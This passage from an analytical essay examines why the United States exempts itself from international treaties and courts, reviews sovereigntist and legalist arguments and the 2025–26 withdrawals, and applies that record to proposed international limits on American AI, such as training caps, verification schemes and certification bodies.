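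The disabilities convention fits the cultural explanation worst, because the Senate rejected it even though its drafters borrowed from American law. Moravcsik also doubts that Americans share one culture on this subject, since the treaties divide them so bitterly and public opinion has consistently favoured closer adherence to human rights norms. Nor can a tradition that dates from the eighteenth century explain by itself a gap that opened two hundred years later. Ignatieff cites work by two of his contributors, Cass Sunstein and Carol Steiker, which suggests that in the 1960s the United States was close to Europe on welfare rights and seemed likely to give up the death penalty.

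### Soldiers abroad

The United States has more troops overseas than any other country, so a court or weapons ban that places no burden on Luxembourg may interfere with American operations. David Scheffer, the American negotiator at Rome, cited the country's worldwide military responsibilities as one reason it sought exceptions to rules it had helped write.

This explanation predicts that Americans will resist rules that affect soldiers, and that other countries with forces abroad will do the same. The exemptions for peacekeepers and the proposed exception for mines in Korea fit the first prediction. On the second, Moravcsik notes that Israel, China, Russia, France and, at first, Britain were wary of a strong criminal court. But Britain and France joined the court, and both have fought abroad since.

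The Law of the Sea Convention fits this explanation worst. American commanders wanted it because their ships and aircraft operate around the world, but the Senate did not approve it.

American resistance to the International Criminal Court is the best-known example of the pattern, but all of these explanations predict it, so it helps little in choosing between them. Cases in which the president and the Senate disagreed are more useful. Military exposure best explains what presidents and the Pentagon have opposed, from the landmine treaty to the Court's jurisdiction over Americans, while a determined Senate minority best explains the failure of treaties that presidents and the Pentagon wanted. The United States was powerful enough to bear the consequences of both kinds of refusal.

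### The sovereigntists

Whether the United States is wrong to behave this way remains disputed. One side of the debate got its name from *The New Sovereigntists*, a critique by Spiro (2000). Spiro described conservative scholars who wanted the country to choose which international rules it followed, but not to isolate itself, an approach he called "international law a la carte".

The sovereigntists' main argument is about democratic consent. Bolton divided Americans into "Globalists", a small and well-organized party of academics, journalists and campaigners, and "Americanists", who were nearly everyone else. He accused the Globalists of using treaties and customary law to take decisions away from voters and give them to judges. He argued that American electorates had examined the death penalty through decades of litigation and largely reaffirmed it, so foreign pressure to abolish it was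 an attack on self-government. When Spain tried to extradite Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, from Britain, Bolton similarly argued that Chileans should decide whether to prosecute him.

Bolton's best example was the test ban treaty. After the Senate rejected it in 1999, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told other governments that the United States still intended to ratify it. The administration said it would keep observing the ban, citing the duty not to defeat the purpose of a signed treaty, which comes from a convention the Senate has never approved. Bolton was right that this was an odd way to treat a Senate vote. Clinton could instead have stopped nuclear tests on his own authority as commander in chief.

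Bolton was also right that some sovereigntist positions have support in both parties. When Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, called the Security Council the only source of legitimacy for using force, Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, replied, "Nobody in the Senate agrees with that." But Bolton's claim to speak for almost all Americans was too strong. By his own account, most of them had never thought about global governance, and the polls Moravcsik cites contradict his claim on human rights treaties.

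Jeremy Rabkin, a political scientist then at Cornell University, argued that the Constitution requires the country to protect its sovereignty, because otherwise the Constitution would not be secure. He added that because other countries want access to American markets, the United States "can afford to safeguard its sovereignty" without losing their cooperation. Other members of the group found specific constitutional problems. Robert Bork, a former judge, thought inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would violate the ban on unreasonable searches. Congress dealt with this by requiring a warrant when the owner of a site refuses entry, so ordinary legislation can resolve at least some of these conflicts.

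In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued that states follow international rules when it suits their interests or when stronger states coerce them, and that the rules themselves have little independent effect. Posner later described "global legalism" as "an excessive faith in the efficacy of international law". Jorgensen (2019), in *Competing Conceptions of the International Rule of Law*, quotes their complaint that the international rule of law is an "inadequately defined" ideal, since its supporters seldom explain whether it requires powerful and weak states to have equal influence. Their theory fits the WTO, where American compliance depended partly on the other side's ability to retaliate. It fits less well with the 2005 memorandum in which Bush tried to make Texas obey the ICJ, since Mexico had no comparable way to punish a refusal.

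Sovereigntists also object to the people who make and apply international rules. Hudson Institute's *Just the Facts* argues against giving legislative power to anyone who is not accountable to American voters, including American judges and officials. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should the United States Obey the Decisions of the International Court of Justice?*, the law professor Ilya Somin complains that most ICJ judges represent dictatorships or, at best, unaccountable elites from democracies. This may be a reason not to join a court, but it is a poor reason to ignore the court's judgments after joining. Judges also do not always vote as their nationality would suggest. In Mexico's death penalty case against the United States, the American judge voted with the majority.

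Spiro answered the group point by point. Goldsmith had asked whether a treaty ban on discrimination by "status" might one day cover weight or beauty. Spiro replied that "due process" and "equal protection" were just as vague until the Supreme Court interpreted them. He noted that international law had long limited how governments treat foreigners, so limits on domestic policy were nothing new. He also argued that member states closely control international organizations, and that the United States loses its say over rules that will affect it anyway when it stays out.

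His comparison with the Constitution is weaker than it looks, because Americans can amend their Constitution and their elected leaders choose the judges who interpret it, but they have much less influence over a UN committee. His forecast was also too confident. He expected globalization to bring the United States into line as consumers and investors punished it, as a boycott of French wine had put pressure on France over its nuclear tests. European companies had $38 billion invested in Texas, and he thought such money would eventually help end the death penalty. The United States did stop executing juvenile offenders, but through a Supreme Court decision, and Texas still executes adults. Rabkin's prediction that other countries would adapt to American preferences has held up better, although the European response to the sanctions on the International Criminal Court may yet test it.

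### The legalists

Harold Koh has been the leading opponent of the sovereigntists, who usually treat sovereignty as freedom from outside control. In *Foreword*, his introduction to a 2003 law review symposium, he defines it as a country's capacity to take part in international affairs. By that definition, obeying international law can increase sovereignty, because it earns the trust a government needs to lead others.

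Koh ranks four kinds of American exceptionalism "in order of ascending opprobrium". He sees little harm in the country's distinctive rights, such as its strong protection of speech, or in its use of different labels, such as "police brutality" for what a treaty calls degrading treatment. The refusal to ratify treaties troubles him more, but he thinks it mainly hurts the United States, which often follows treaties it has not ratified and gets too little credit for it.

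Koh considers double standards the worst form of American exceptionalism. In an article for The American Prospect, he gives the example of an administration that denied Geneva Convention hearings to prisoners at Guantánamo and then condemned others for denying the conventions' protections to captured Americans. He argues that such conduct makes the country look hypocritical and weakens rules that Americans may need themselves. Koh also believes in a good kind of exceptionalism. When he was a child, his father, a South Korean diplomat, went to the White House to plead for the life of a prime minister whom the army had overthrown. An American official assured the family that the man would not be harmed. Koh concludes that American leadership can save people whom nobody else can, though he adds that Washington then supported the military government for decades.

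Koh's remedy is what he calls transnational legal process. Campaigners, officials and courts repeatedly confront a government with an international rule, their disputes produce interpretations of it, and those interpretations gradually become part of domestic law. The response to the CIA's interrogation programme broadly followed this course and ended in statutes that still restrict interrogators. Koh also hoped that each act of American cooperation with the International Criminal Court would help undo Bush's renunciation of the Rome Statute, but American help with the Court's Ukraine cases ended soon after Trump returned to office. The process seems to have lasting effects when it ends in a statute, but much weaker ones when it depends on a president's policy.

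Sovereigntists accuse legalists of wanting exceptions too. Koh has argued that international law should allow humanitarian interventions without Security Council approval, and Goldsmith finds this hard to reconcile with taking legal rules seriously. The criticism is fair because the exception would mostly benefit countries strong enough to intervene.

The legalists also have trouble showing harm. Moravcsik found very little evidence that American refusals had damaged the country's foreign policy or slowed the spread of human rights. Nearly every other government ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child even though the United States had not. This supports Koh's view that failing to ratify does little damage abroad, but it does not test his claim about double standards, for which the evidence is patchy. American commanders lost contact with Latin American officers during the campaign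 for immunity agreements, but most governments kept working with the United States.

### A democratic hegemon

Somin and John McGinnis, another law professor, went further than most sovereigntists. Their 2006 paper, *Should International Law Be Part of Our Law?*, argues that American law is often better for foreigners than international law is.

They criticize "raw" international law, meaning rules that neither Congress nor the Senate has adopted, especially customary law. They argue that democracy is the political process most likely to produce good rules, and that customary law comes from a much less democratic process. Dictatorships helped shape it, scholars influence its content, and most citizens know almost nothing about it. Worldwide rules also make it harder for people to escape a bad law by moving to another country.

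McGinnis and Somin also argue that American laws that affect foreigners will not be perfect but should be "better on average than raw international law" (Opinio Juris' *McGinnis and Somin on Customary International Law*, 2006). They reason that the United States, as the largest economic and military power, gains a great deal from a peaceful and prosperous world, so it has strong reasons to provide benefits that other countries share. In a blog post, Opinio Juris' *Varieties of American Exceptionalism*, McGinnis adds that a democracy of immigrants should care more about foreigners than past empires did.

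The main objection is that foreigners cannot vote in American elections. McGinnis and Somin trust democracy because it makes lawmakers answer to the people who live under their laws, but Congress does not answer to a Mexican farmer or an Afghan prisoner. McGinnis and Somin could reply that many foreigners have no real vote at home either, and that American self-interest protects them even though they cannot vote in the United States. Self-interest does protect foreigners when they and Americans want the same thing, as they did in saving the ozone layer.

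The argument works much less well when a policy benefits Americans and harms foreigners, as with the cotton subsidies that hurt Brazilian farmers and the 2006 law that stopped many foreign prisoners from suing over their treatment. American voters eventually supported limits on interrogation, which shows that a democracy can protect outsiders, but those limits drew on treaties that other countries had helped to write. The argument also depends on American dominance. If the country's share of the world economy falls, its share of the benefits from helping others falls too.

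Even if the claim is correct, it does not extend to treaties that the Senate has approved. McGinnis and Somin do not object to those treaties, and they see no reason to let presidents set them aside at will. McGinnis (2022) still held that international law should bind people in the United States only through a treaty or statute. He argued that this would help human rights, because conservatives would have less reason to fear that human rights would be used against American practices.

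### Withdrawals since 2025

For most of this debate, both sides assumed that the United States would belong to most international bodies and argue about the terms. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the country out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. Both withdrawals took effect a year later. In February 2025 he withdrew the country from the UN Human Rights Council and ordered a review of every international organization and treaty that it belonged to. In July the administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026.

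The review led to the list of sixty-six organizations that Trump announced in January 2026, thirty-one of which belong to the UN system. The administration called them wasteful, badly run or contrary to American interests. That may be a reasonable view of some of the smaller ones, such as the committees on cotton and on lead and zinc. But the list also includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty that the Senate approved in 1992, and the International Law Commission, which wrote the 1994 draft for a criminal court that American negotiators had largely liked. It also includes the body completing the work of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, which the United States did much to create. Trump told officials to stop taking part in and funding any listed UN body that the United States cannot formally leave, as far as the law allows.

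Trump has not left the UN itself, where the United States has a veto, or the International Atomic Energy Agency. His administration has also set up new groups, such as Pax Silica, whose members it chooses.

Much of this is not exemptionalism. A government that leaves the climate convention and rejects its purpose has stopped supporting the convention's rules, so it is not asking other countries to follow them while exempting itself. Leaving the protocols on consular and diplomatic disputes was closer to exemptionalism, because the United States still expected other countries to obey the underlying conventions.

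Other recent conduct fits the definition well. In August 2025, the United States published its annual reports on human rights in other countries but missed the deadline for its own report to the UN's human rights review. The campaign against the International Criminal Court fits it only partly. In the sanctions order, the United States demands an exemption for Americans and certain allies, but dismantling the Court would also protect the Sudanese and Russian suspects whom earlier American governments wanted to see on trial. Koh's image of the United States as a flying buttress, supporting the building from outside, no longer fits a country that stops paying and imposes sanctions.

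The withdrawals also do not fit the usual explanations, in which presidents build international institutions and Congress resists them. Now a president is leaving bodies that Congress funded and a treaty that the Senate approved. Some sovereigntists have long wanted presidents to have this power. An essay in Law & Liberty argues that the president should have the primary authority to end international obligations. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from democratic consent, since one person can then cancel what two-thirds of the Senate agreed to. Bolton's supporters might answer that voters elected the president. Stewart Patrick's *John Bolton Sovereignty Warrior* called Bolton's approach "narrow, defensive, and ultimately self-defeating" in 2018.

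Some exits will be easier to reverse than others. Biden rejoined the Paris agreement in 2021 without a Senate vote, and a future president could do so again after returning to the climate convention. Lawyers disagree about whether that return would need a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. If it does, the Senate could block it, as it has blocked US entry into other treaties.

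## What the treaty record implies about limits on American AI

The treaty record suggests that a United States far ahead of every other country in AI would reject outside limits on how it used that lead. The argument has three premises:

1. A country's past conduct toward outside constraint predicts its future conduct.
2. The United States has mostly refused constraints that let outsiders judge Americans.
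3. Many proposed limits on AI would let outsiders judge Americans.

If all three are true, a dominant United States would probably refuse those limits.

The journalist Robert Wright makes part of this argument in Nonzero's *Winning the AI Race Could Be Bad*. He lists American attacks that he considers violations of the UN Charter, from Grenada in 1983 to Venezuela in January 2026. China has not launched a military assault on another country since 1979, and he does not think it obvious that American dominance through AI would be safer than Chinese dominance. But for most of that period China was much less able to attack distant countries, so its restraint may partly reflect weakness.

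Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, are more optimistic about American compliance. They expect Americans to obey an AI treaty, more or less, because American law would enforce it, and they expect China to cheat. The execution of José Medellín shows that American law does not always enforce treaties. Their prediction also applies only if the United States joins, which they urge it not to do. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, also call it "foolish" to accept binding constraints on American AI, so both pairs of critics want the outcome that the argument predicts.

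### How well the record predicts

The United States has sometimes accepted outside inspectors and judges, so its famous refusals are not representative of its whole record. It let Soviet inspectors live beside a missile plant in Utah, and for two decades it usually complied with trade judges' rulings. It has resisted most when outsiders it could not block might judge its soldiers, leaders or criminal courts. An AI treaty would meet similar resistance if it covered military systems, but perhaps less if it covered only commercial ones.

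The United States could also reject an AI treaty and still limit its own AI, as it long limited its use of landmines without joining the treaty that bans them, though a later president could quickly drop those limits.

A harder problem is that dominance would change the conditions under which the United States built its record. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how Washington could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper describes a "power shift problem", in which a government's behaviour while other states constrain it may reveal little about its behaviour once they cannot. It also describes a "type shift problem", in which a country's intentions change as its leaders change or as it nears dominance. The sudden end of American help for the International Criminal Court over Ukraine is an example of a type shift.

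Both problems make any forecast less certain, but neither makes the United States more likely to accept limits on its AI. A country that refused foreign judges when it had strong rivals would need them even less if it had no rivals.

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to accept outside limits on its nuclear program. Its representative Bernard Baruch proposed a UN authority that would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, including in America, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, so it would have kept its monopoly until every other country was under control. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and rejected the plan. The offer is only a partial test of whether a dominant United States would accept outside limits, because the plan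 protected its lead, its leaders expected to lose the monopoly eventually, and the Senate never had to vote on it.

### Shared danger and the missing rival

AI might be an exception because it could endanger the country that builds it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. It concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by racing whatever the other did.

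Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a safety treaty "fanciful" in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a lead of a few months could be decisive, so each side would be too tempted to cheat, and too afraid that the other would, for a treaty to hold. He and supporters of a treaty disagree largely about whether winning the race would be safe for the winner. Donald Trump's officials have dismissed existential risk, so for now the case for mutual restraint is unlikely to persuade them.

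Even American leaders who feared losing control of AI might not want foreign inspectors. With no close rival, they could restrict American laboratories by statute and stop other countries from building dangerous systems, and there would be no comparable foreign programme for them to negotiate limits on. Aschenbrenner similarly recommends that the United States use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", as he says it did with nuclear nonproliferation. A shared danger could therefore lead to strict rules that the United States enforces but is exempt from.

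Arms control appealed to Washington because it offered a chance to limit and inspect a rival's weapons. Dominance removes that appeal, which strengthens the inference from the treaty record, but a lead in AI might not cancel China's nuclear deterrent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless American development slows. The two governments then agree on inspections that fall mostly on the United States, perhaps in return for Chinese access to older American models. The United States has never accepted such one-sided arms inspections from a rival, though it has also never faced that threat.

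### Three proposals compared with past treaties

The limits the United States accepted usually had some of five features: a capable rival, reciprocal terms, verifiable rules, no independent judge of breaches, and tolerable burdens at home. Published proposals to limit AI differ widely on all five.

The most detailed proposal is a treaty with China that would cap AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that amount. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese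 inspectors at the site. Owners would have to use a monitored facility for any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A council of only the United States and China at first would govern the treaty by consensus. Surprise inspections would also need consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an inspected country no such right. The veto would make the treaty easier for Americans to accept but would weaken it if either country cheated.

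The rules on leaving would be much harder to accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the START nuclear treaty of 1991 perhaps the closest precedent for such limits. START had a fifteen-year term and let either side leave on six months' notice. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, requires twelve months' notice, and makes a departing country surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If that country then tried to build superintelligence, it would still face "Protective Actions", which could include military strikes. The United States has withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile, INF and Open Skies treaties, but it could leave this one only by giving up the technology in dispute.

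Verification is also contested. Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. Scher and colleagues would count chips instead, since training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized ones. Counting chips is a good way to monitor large data centres but a weaker way to monitor research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. They therefore want to restrict research too, which would mean interviewing scientists and tracking where they work.

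An international body with authority over American laboratories would require a different kind of concession. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for certifying countries. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The United States probably could not be certified unless outsiders examined how it regulated its companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. McBride and Thierer doubt that companies and governments would give foreign inspectors the access to models, data and code that such checks require.

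*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) discusses a "Windfall Trust" for all living people, which would redirect a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to uses that benefit the world. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries coordinate how they manage computing power, data, algorithms and chips.

| | Training cap with China | Certification body | Windfall Trust |
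|---|---|---|---|
| Capable rival | China, while it stays close | None required | None |
| Reciprocity | Equal rights for both countries | Equal rules, but leading laboratories face the most scrutiny | Low; the most successful companies pay |
| Verifiability | Fairly high for large data centres, low for research | Depends on access to company secrets | Fairly high if companies report profits honestly |
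| Who judges breaches | A council on which the United States has a veto | The international body | Unsettled; probably the trust or national courts |
| Cost to domestic interests | Very high | Moderate, or high if the body can block a model | Depends on the percentage |
| Closest precedent | INF Treaty and START | Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections | Payments for oil under the Law of the Sea Convention |

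The training cap matches the accepted treaties best on everything except how much the United States would have to give up. The INF Treaty left both countries with other missiles that could hit the same targets, but the cap would stop the main business of some of America's most valuable companies. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would also give up its lead. A more permissive cap with an ordinary right of withdrawal would be much closer to what the Senate has approved before. But the cap is attractive because the United States has a rival, and it would lose that appeal if the American lead became secure.

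The Additional Protocol suggests that the United States might let a certification body inspect its commercial laboratories if it could exclude activities for national security reasons, as it can under the protocol. That exclusion would matter more for AI than for nuclear power, because a bank and an army can use the same model. American officials could exclude the most capable systems, which are the ones other countries would most want inspected.

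The Windfall Trust has the worst prospects because it would send American companies' money to an international body, which is what sovereigntists disliked about the Law of the Sea Convention's oil payments. But China would gain if Washington refused and offered developing countries nothing. Roytburg reports that China presents its new World AI Cooperation Organization to those countries as a way to share AI.

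Americans have been more willing to share a technology through a body they controlled. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States wanted an American-led satellite network in the 1960s, partly to win support abroad in its contest with the Soviet Union. The American member of the resulting organization, Intelsat, began with 61 per cent of the votes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a similar joint project to build human-level AI. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and other founding democracies would share the rest. This fits the American record well, but the other founders would have little power to stop the United States, and countries outside the project would have none.

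### Domestic law as a substitute

Perhaps American law, courts and elections could restrain American AI without foreign help. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should focus on domestic rules because the present political climate does not favour ambitious global governance. It adds that a country with working domestic rules could make better use of a later chance to cooperate. McBride and Thierer also value the First Amendment as a protection against government control of what AI systems may say.

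Domestic institutions can act quickly and have real power over companies. In June 2026 a demand from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. But foreigners mainly need protection from the American government, which domestic institutions limit less effectively. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

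Congress might also learn of an attack too late. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without approval must report it within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days. An attack with AI-designed weapons might be over by then. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can inform only eight congressional leaders of a covert operation, and can sometimes delay even that. Patell and Guest suggest tightening these rules. They warn that the wording matters, because one earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week.

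American law has sometimes protected foreigners well, as with the 2015 limits on interrogation. But Congress passed those limits more than a decade after the CIA began its programme, and a country that had lost its independence to an AI-enabled attack could not wait that long.

### Commitments made before a lead is secure

Some writers therefore propose that governments make promises before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* imagines the United States and China agreeing to share some future resources while each still fears that the other might dominate. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that such deals must come "early, or never", because terms agreed before the parties know the outcome tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later terms reflect bargaining power. It also warns that people might commit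 to terms they do not yet understand, and proposes a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can stake.

The United States is easier to bring into an agreement early, but early consent does not keep it there. It accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice without knowing who would sue it, then withdrew after Nicaragua sued. An early AI agreement would need a way to deter withdrawal even by a country that had become far stronger than its partners.

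Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that refuse instructions that would breach a chosen treaty. These designs avoid one common American objection, to foreign judges, but they give foreigners or a machine physical power over American capabilities, which sovereigntists would probably like even less. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept their more drastic measures today. Developers also cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests.

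Time may run out even for a less demanding agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI between two rivals. Each has reason to cooperate as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from the pause. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier in less and less time, leaving less time to respond. In the paper's example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest that cheaper monitoring could prolong cooperation more than goodwill could.

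Aschenbrenner wants the United States to wait until it has clearly won before offering China a deal, in which it would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. By then China would have little means of enforcing the promise, and Washington has already denied that a similar pledge to Iran is legally binding.
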